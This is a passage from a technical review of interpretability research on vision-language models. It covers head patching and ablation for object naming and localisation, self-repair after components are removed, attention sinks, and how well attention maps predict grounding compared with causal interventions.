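The fraction also becomes unstable when removing the object hardly changes the perplexity. If the perplexity is 2.2 without the object and 2.0 with it, a patched perplexity of 2.8 gives a fraction of −3. If the other 49 pairs give 0.02 each, this one pair lowers the mean from 0.02 to −0.04. Such pairs are a particular risk with the yes/no question, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the models often answered "yes" after the object was removed. If the perplexity is lower without the object than with it, the denominator changes sign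 and a helpful patch counts as harmful. Reporting the median, or leaving out pairs with a small gap, would reduce these problems.

Patching only the prompt tokens, as the method text describes, has a further limit for bounding boxes. The model computes most of the coordinates at the answer positions, which still attend to an image without the object. A head that normally collects the object's edges while the model writes the coordinates could therefore have a mediation fraction near zero.

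### Where the influential heads are

Most non-zero values were in layers 11–16 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 16–22 in InternVL-3.5 for both tasks, and nearly all heads outside these ranges had values close to zero. The heads that influenced localisation were few and concentrated, while more heads influenced naming, including some in earlier layers.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that a few heads mediate nearly the entire effect. Patching one head at a time can't establish this, because the heads' individual effects may not add up to their combined effect. A direct test would be to copy the top ten heads together and check whether the model draws the right box again.

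They also describe the heads for naming and localisation as largely distinct. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to localisation and spatial relations, using up to 50 pairs of What's Up photographs per model. For each study, the table shows how many heads appear in both tasks' lists of 50 heads, and how many would be expected to if both lists were drawn at random from the whole model.

| Tasks compared | Models | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 50 | Expected by chance in top 50 |
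|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and localisation | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, InternVL-3.5-8B | 1–2 | 15–20 | 1.6–2.4 |
| Localisation and relations | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2–3 | 3–7 | 1.6–3.2 |

Naming and localisation share 20 of their top 50 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about eight times as many as expected by chance. Much of this overlap could arise because both tasks use the same part of the network, since two random lists of 50 heads drawn only from layers 11–16 would share about 13. Still, with 40 per cent of their heads in common, the two sets are hard to describe as largely distinct.

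The top heads for localisation and for relations overlap surprisingly little below the top ten. If the rankings were reliable, two lists of 50 heads from similar layers should share more heads. Heads below the top few probably have values so close to zero that noise determines their rank. Ranking the heads for the same task on two halves of the photographs would show how much agreement to expect. Without that comparison, a small overlap isn't good evidence of separate mechanisms.

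Liu and colleagues calculated the mediation fraction from the mean negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The earlier example then gives

$$\frac{\ln 6 - \ln 3}{\ln 6 - \ln 2} \approx 0.63$$

instead of 0.75, so values from the two studies aren't directly comparable. They also kept only relation pairs in which the model answered correctly with the object present and did worse without it, which avoids many of the unstable denominators.

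In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the strongest heads for both tasks were around layers 11–16. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads for relations were concentrated in layers 16–20, while localisation effects were weaker and more spread out. The blocking experiments found the reverse for Qwen, with localisation depending mostly on layers 16–23 and relations on a wider range. Both results can be true if many heads in those layers each contribute a little to the box, because blocking the layers would disable all of these heads, while copying any one of them would restore almost nothing.

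### Switching off the heads in order of influence

Patching shows that a head can restore part of the answer, but not that the model needs that head. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this with cumulative head ablation. They ranked the heads by mediation fraction and set the outputs of more and more of them to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. As a control, they removed heads with mediation fractions near zero.

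Removing the localisation heads lowered localisation accuracy much more than removing the same number of control heads, which had only a slight effect even when a large share of them was removed. Removing the naming heads also severely harmed localisation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as support for the two-step account they drew from the layer curves, in which the model identifies an object before it determines the object's extent.

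A simpler explanation is that naming and localisation share heads. Removing the top 50 naming heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B also removes 20 of its top 50 localisation heads, so localisation should get worse whether or not it depends on naming. Removing only the naming heads that are not among the top 50 localisation heads would avoid this problem.

Another possibility is that zeroing the naming heads damages the model more generally. These heads may support several tasks, for example by carrying image information that the text tokens need for any answer. Zeroing dozens of them may also leave later layers with vectors they can't process normally. Localisation would be among the first abilities to fail because it requires several exact numbers.

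The control shows that removing an equally large set of heads doesn't always do the same damage. The damage could still be a general effect of removing active heads in the middle layers, because the control heads were chosen for having almost no effect and most of them probably lie in other layers. A stricter control would remove random heads from the same middle layers, with outputs of similar size.

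If the model identifies an object before locating it, as the two-step account holds, removing heads that matter only for localisation should leave naming intact. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report only localisation accuracy in this experiment, so their results can't show whether naming also depends on localisation.

Liu and colleagues measured both tasks and found that localisation declined fastest when they removed the localisation heads, while relation accuracy declined fastest when they removed the relation heads. General damage alone would not produce this pattern, so the rankings identify heads that matter more for one task than the other.

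But removing the localisation heads also sharply lowered relation accuracy. By the reasoning behind the two-step account, this would mean that the model must localise objects before it can relate them. Liu and colleagues reject that conclusion because, in their erasure experiment, the model could still answer relation questions correctly when it failed to box the objects. They propose that both tasks use the same rough information about the objects. Naming and localisation could also share such information, with neither coming first.

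They also removed the heads with the most negative mediation fractions, and performance gradually declined. It should have improved if these heads worked against the right answer, so a negative value in a patching experiment doesn't mean that the head is harmful in normal use.

### When other components make up for the loss

Removing a single head can make it seem less important than it is, because later components may compensate. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "dog", a later head adds 1, and a feed-forward layer subtracts 1, for a total of 3. When the first head is removed, the later head adds 2.5 and the feed-forward layer subtracts only 0.5. The total falls by only 1, to 2, although the first head contributed 3.

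In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, and named it after the monster that grows new heads. They measured each layer's contribution to the model's top answer on factual prompts in two ways. One was to pass the layer's output straight to the model's output stage. The other was to replace that output with values from other prompts and measure how far the answer's logit fell.

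The second number should be at least as large as the first, since replacing a layer also disrupts everything that depends on it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed much more after an earlier one was replaced, and feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less, though these changes only partly compensated for the replacement.

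Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after removing single heads in several families of language models. The effect varied greatly in size between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. When a head's output is missing, this rescaling can enlarge what remains, so the logit partly recovers without any other head compensating.

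*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from components that already oppose a head in the intact model and have less to oppose once it is removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in a vision model without a language component. The compensation depended on what the removed blocks had computed, not just on the size of the change.

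The evidence for compensation is less direct in VLMs. Kim and colleagues replaced the image information in one head at a time and measured the effect on the logit of the object's name. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit difference. They suggest that other heads may have compensated, but they did not measure whether those heads changed. Each head's effect would also be small if the contribution were spread across many heads.

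To avoid relying on single heads, Kim and colleagues disabled many random combinations and fitted a linear model that estimates each head's contribution:

$$\hat\pi(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b.$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is disabled, $\theta$ holds the estimated contributions, and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit, scaled so that the true value is 0 with all heads disabled and 1 with none disabled. In each of ten models, the formula explained more than 77 per cent of the variation on average. Adding the heads' separate contributions therefore accounts for most of the effect, which suggests that much of the weakness of single heads comes from the effect being spread across many heads.

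They then compared restoring heads with removing them. In the first test, they disabled every head and restored the most important ones until the logit passed 0.8. In the second, they started with the intact model and removed the most important heads until the logit fell below 0.2. Removal took far more heads than restoration, and the difference grew with model size. A small set of heads can thus be sufficient for the model to name an object without being necessary, because the other heads hold much of the same information.

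*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* describes its knockout results as almost complete rerouting, a stronger form of the compensation seen in text models. But the noise experiment used question-token vectors from an undisturbed run, so these tokens already contained the object's name before any attention was blocked. The last token may have used this existing copy. Showing active compensation would require measuring what the question tokens and later heads contribute before and after attention is blocked, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers.

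A spare copy and an active repair have the same consequence for choosing how many heads to disable. If either lets the second five visual retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B compensate for losing the first five, removing heads one at a time could make all ten look unimportant.

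## What attention maps say, and where knockouts disagree with them

Many researchers look for visual grounding using only attention maps, because one ordinary run of the model produces the attention weights for every layer and head. They have located grounding in very different layers, partly because they score the maps differently.

### Three ways to score a map

Let $a(v)$ be the weight that a text token gives to image token $v$, in one head or averaged over a layer. If $V$ is the set of all image tokens and $B$ the set of box tokens, the attention share of the box is

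$$p(B) = \frac{\sum_{v \in B} a(v)}{\sum_{v \in V} a(v)}.$$

Some papers report only the attention mass on an object, not its share of the attention on the image. Suppose the image receives 0.4 of each token's attention early in an answer and 0.2 later, and half of that always goes to the dog. The dog's mass falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although its share stays at 50 per cent.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen box token receives more attention than a randomly chosen image token outside the box. It is 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one, and depends only on how the tokens rank by attention. Pointing accuracy is the percentage of images in which the image token that receives the most attention lies in the box.

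These measures can disagree about the same map. Suppose an image has 100 tokens, four of them in the box. One background token takes 50 per cent of the attention on the image, each box token takes 5 per cent, and the other 95 tokens share the remaining 30 per cent. The box's share is 20 per cent, five times what it would be if attention were uniform, and the AUROC is 95/96, or 0.99. But the map's peak is on the background token, so a measure that uses only the peak would count the map as a miss.

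*Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap like this on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. Across five models, the average attention map had an AUROC of 0.715, but its highest point was on the target in only 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.3 per cent for a randomly chosen token.

### Early layers or late ones?

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) computed each layer's AUROC on 100 images from Visual-CoT, a dataset in which annotators boxed the evidence for each question. The AUROC peaked at about 0.75 to 0.77 in layers 0–5 of Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has 40 layers, it peaked in layers 15–20.

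In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used Visual-CoT but found focused attention in deeper layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6–11 give the image little attention, and layers 16–26 concentrate on the evidence. They report similar trends in other model families, including Qwen.

The peak is at 38–53 per cent of the model's depth in GLM, and the focused layers are at 50–84 per cent in LLaVA, so these two results are not far apart. The Qwen3-VL models are the exception, with peaks in the first 17 to 21 per cent. Raghu and Pandev link this to the models' design, which feeds image features into several layers of the language model, not only its input.

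The design can't be the whole explanation. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models on V\* and found the opposite. Pointing accuracy in the first quarter of the layers was between 0 and 9 per cent in all ten models they studied. At the best layer, it reached 75 per cent in the 2B model and 80 per cent in the 8B model, where the best layer was near the middle.

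The choice of measure could explain much of this difference. At an AUROC of 0.75, about a quarter of the background tokens still receive more attention than a typical box token. A V\* image has about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so that is some 800 tokens. The early layers may favour the object's general area without singling it out. Some of their AUROC may also not depend on the question, since a map that is always strongest at the centre of a photograph will often cover the main object. Scoring the same maps against the box of a different object in the image would test this.

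AUROC can also underrate the later layers. If a layer attends strongly to five tokens in a box of 100 and attends to the other 95 no more than to background, its attention always peaks on the object, but its AUROC is only about 0.53. This is less of a problem on V\*, where the boxes cover less than 0.5% of the tokens. Computing both measures on the same images would show how much of the disagreement remains.

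An attention map also depends on which text token it is read from. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) compared Qwen3.5-4B's attention to an object with its attention to an equally large area of background. When the model was about to write a visual fact, such as the "kite" in "the kite is blue", ten selected heads gave the object about 75 per cent of their combined attention to the two areas. At the final answer the object's share was 50 per cent, so a map taken only there would miss these heads' earlier focus on the object.

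The best layer may also depend on the task. *Beyond Static Cropping* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with and without the question to see which layers responded to it most. On the simple questions in POPE, the response peaked sharply in the middle layers. On A-OKVQA, which requires more reasoning, it was broader and stronger in later layers.

But a layer that responds strongly to the question doesn't necessarily locate the object. When Fu and colleagues used this response alone to choose a layer for each question, the maps pointed to the object in 48.6 per cent of cases on COCO, compared with 72.3 per cent for their method. They also found more direct evidence that the best layer can change with the dataset. In InternVL3-1B, maps from a group of later layers pointed to the object in 71 to 72 per cent of cases on RefCOCO but only 45 to 49 per cent on COCO, where layer 14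 reached 58 per cent.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large amount of attention regardless of the question. Language models usually have one at or near the start of the text, where heads can put attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues define a visual sink as an image token outside the target box that receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image. At one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens received 66 per cent of the attention on the image.

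Zhang and colleagues traced these sinks to their keys, which point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When they gave this key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention on the image.

They then removed the part of the sinks' keys that attracts attention. In four models, pointing accuracy rose from 0 to between 16 and 72 per cent, but question-answering accuracy changed by at most three points. The freed attention went back to the text sink, so the target gained none and became the most attended image token only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The answers hardly changed because the sinks' value vectors are very small. The sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output.

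Attention sinks are not harmless in every model, so a researcher has to check what a sink contributes before dismissing it. In Gemma-4, most layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink. The image sinks that take its place have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them can change the output considerably.

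Sinks make it risky to choose a layer by how concentrated its attention is. In Qwen3-VL-8B, sinks are strongest at layer 30 of 36, where the most attended token is never in the target box. Zhang and colleagues call this the "peak layer", referring to the peak in sink attention rather than in grounding.

They look for this peak only in the last three quarters of the network, on the grounds that attention localises objects poorly before that. Without this rule, the peak would move to layer 1 in Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, layer 3 in InternVL3-8B and layer 8 in Gemma-4-12B. In InternVL3.5-2B, the rule practically determines the result, since the reported peak is layer 7 of 28, the first layer it allows. They class this model as free of sinks, but this is true only of its later layers, because every model had tokens above the 100-fold threshold in the first quarter of its layers.

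Deleting the most attended tokens from the map to remove sinks would often delete the object too. In the three models classed as free of sinks, between 25 and 86 per cent of the tokens above the threshold were in the target box. Using single heads avoids part of the problem, because the heads that attend most to sinks attend little to the target. Averaging over a layer mixes these heads with the ones that attend to the object.

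### Choosing layers without labelled boxes

Fu and colleagues avoid sinks by comparing attention under two prompts, the actual question and "Write a general description of the image." If a token draws equal attention under both, that attention can't show what the question is about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average attention map peaked at the top-left token for 89 per cent of COCO questions. Its peak fell on the object for 9.7 per cent, about half as often as a randomly chosen token would.

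For each head, let $m$ be the total attention on the image under the question and $P$ its distribution over the image tokens, and let $m'$ and $P'$ be the same quantities under the general prompt. With all text tokens counted as one outcome, the change in the head's attention splits exactly into two parts:

$$D = D_{\text{bin}}(m \,\|\, m') + m\,D(P \,\|\, P').$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, here in bits. $D_{\text{bin}}$ is the two-outcome version, for image and text. The first term measures how much the question changes the head's total attention to the image, and the second measures how much it changes where in the image the head attends.

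Suppose a head gives the image 40 per cent of its attention under the general prompt and 50 per cent under the question, while the dog's share of this rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The first term is only about 0.03 bits. The second is

$$0.5\left(0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.8}\right) = 0.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Fu and colleagues compute the second term for every head and subtract its value on a plain grey image, which removes changes that come from the wording alone. They set negative results to zero, sum across the heads in each layer and average over many questions. The layers with the highest totals get the most weight in the final map.

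Although none of this uses boxes, the totals' rank correlation with the layers' pointing accuracy on new images was between 0.68 and 0.92. The table compares the final map with two alternatives by pointing accuracy (%), averaged over six models, or five for V\*.

| Map | COCO | RefCOCO | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 22.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer chosen with labelled boxes | 73.1 | 65.7 | 24.3 |
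| Layers weighted without labels | 72.3 | 67.4 | 21.0 |

The method relies on some labels, because Fu and colleagues used labelled COCO images to choose the general prompt, the shade of grey and how strongly to favour the top layers. The unlabelled questions also have to resemble the intended task. When the weights came from V\* questions, SmolVLM-500M's pointing accuracy on COCO fell from 71.8 to 45.5 per cent.

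### Does looking at the object predict a right answer?

Wang and colleagues measured the attention of five heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the model began to answer 166 V\* questions. The evidence box received 22.1 per cent of these heads' attention to the image when the answer was correct and 11.0 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy was 63.4 per cent in the quarter of questions where the box received the smallest share and 90.7 per cent in the quarter where it received the largest.

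*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right evidence even when they answer wrongly. The two findings are compatible because the boxes covered only 0.83 per cent of the image tokens on average. Even on wrong answers, the five heads gave the evidence about 13 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image tokens.

The link between attention to the object and correctness held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, with confidence intervals above zero in nine. But it is too weak to judge single answers. The correlation in Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in correctness. The link may also partly reflect object size, since larger objects tend to receive more attention and to be easier to recognise. To correct for this in Qwen3.5-4B, Wang and colleagues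 divided the object box's share of attention by its share of the image tokens. The result still predicted correctness, but a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 66 per cent of the time.

Attention mass is harder to interpret in long answers. Raghu and Pandev found that the mass on the evidence fell by 53 to 91 per cent between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer. They conclude that the models disengage from the evidence, but the mass would also fall if the growing text diluted attention to the whole image. In Qwen3.5-4B, Wang and colleagues found that attention to the image fell at roughly the rate dilution would produce. The box's share of that image attention fell much less, from 53 to 40 per cent.

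Wang and colleagues tested whether restoring the lost attention would help. At every step of the answer, they added

$$\beta \ln \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_0}$$

to the scores that four heads of Qwen3.5-4B gave to all image tokens. Here $n_{\text{text}}$ is the current number of text tokens, $n_0$ is the number at the end of the prompt, and $\beta$ sets the strength. If the text has grown tenfold, $\beta = 1$ multiplies every image token's term in the softmax by ten, which offsets the dilution, and $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies it by about three.

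Accuracy was 74.1 per cent without the change and 74.1, 73.9 and 74.2 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It hardly changed, probably because $\beta$ strengthens attention to the object and the background by the same factor, which leaves the box's share of the attention on the image unchanged. The result doesn't show that attention to the object is unimportant. It also comes from a different model than the 22.1 and 11.0 per cent figures, and its confidence interval allows for an effect of nearly two points in either direction.

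Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they spread the sinks' attention over the other image tokens in proportion to what each already received. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat. Because the increase was proportional, this method also left the ratio of attention between the target and the ordinary background unchanged. Testing whether that ratio matters would require moving attention from the background to the target, as Gandikota and Bau did when they redirected gaze heads to one comic panel.

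### Causal tracing in the vision encoder

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, compared the location of image tokens with their causal effect. They added noise to an image, restored one token's vector at one layer of CLIP's vision encoder, and measured how much of the lost similarity between image and caption came back. Over 100 samples, this recovery had a correlation of only 0.062 with the overlap between the token's patch and the object's box. Correlations for six larger VLMs were also close to zero, from about −0.02 to 0.09.

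This suggests that influential vectors are not confined to the object, which fits the evidence that the encoder spreads information across the image. But the overlap measure weakens the result. Kumar S and colleagues used the IoU of a single patch and the whole box, which for a patch inside the box is the patch's area divided by the box's. In one example, they count a highly influential token with an IoU of 0.049 as poorly aligned, but a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size would have about the same score. Other influential tokens did not overlap the box at all, so the mismatch is real in some cases, but recording whether each patch lies inside the box would measure it better.

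The CLIP result is also not evidence about attention in the language model, because the restored vectors are in the encoder and the outcome is a similarity score. After encoding, the box tokens can be enough to answer a question. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B only these tokens for 524 questions, and it answered 60.7 per cent correctly, compared with 60.1 per cent with the full image and 38.0 per cent with the same number of tokens from elsewhere.

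### Where maps and knockouts disagree

The table compares the layers where attention maps are most focused with the layers where the interventions from earlier sections (patching, redirection and blocking) have the most effect.

| Model | Maps | Relative depth | Interventions | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Focused attention, layers 16–26 | 50–84% | Most influential heads, layers 11–16 | 34–53% |
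| Qwen3-VL-8B | Highest AUROC, layers 0–5 | 0–17% | Most gaze heads, layers 20–28 | 56–81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Five strongest heads in the 3B model, layers 24–27 | 67–78% | Largest localisation loss in the 7B model, layers 16–23 | 57–86% |

Attention maps and knockouts roughly agree for Qwen2.5-VL, although the models compared differ in size. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention is most focused after the layers with the most influential heads. Huang and colleagues' blocking experiments suggest that the model needs this late attention to locate objects but hardly needs it to answer GQA questions, a difference that the attention map alone can't show.

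The redirection experiment in Qwen3-VL-8B is evidence against treating layers 0–5 as the main site of grounding, because heads in much later layers could change which part of the image the model described. The early layers may still contribute. Blocking attention to the box in layers 0–5, and then in an equally wide window near the middle, would compare the two directly.

Attention maps have been more reliable for finding heads than for finding layers. Qwen3.5-4B has 128 heads that can attend to individual image tokens. Wang and colleagues ranked these heads by their attention to evidence boxes and disabled the top four. Accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent when four random heads from the same layers were disabled. Part of this loss may come from unfinished reasoning, because 327 of the 1,396 responses reached the length limit, compared with 24 in the control. But in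 a separate test without reasoning, disabling eight heads chosen in a similar way lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 36.8 per cent, while disabling random heads had no effect.

An attention map can replace an intervention when the aim is only to find the object, because we can check the map against labelled boxes. A map can also be used to select regions to enlarge. Giving the models an enlarged crop chosen with Fu and colleagues' map raised their accuracy on V\* by 6.0 points when they had to choose among the answer options.

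A map that locates the object more accurately isn't always better at showing what the answer depends on. Fu and colleagues tested this by hiding or revealing parts of the image in order of their rank on each map and tracking the probability of the model's original answer. Their map did best on COCO, but on TextVQA, where the questions are about text in photographs, even plain average attention did better than their map. A map can narrow down which layers, heads or regions to test, but showing that the model relies on them still requires intervening on them.
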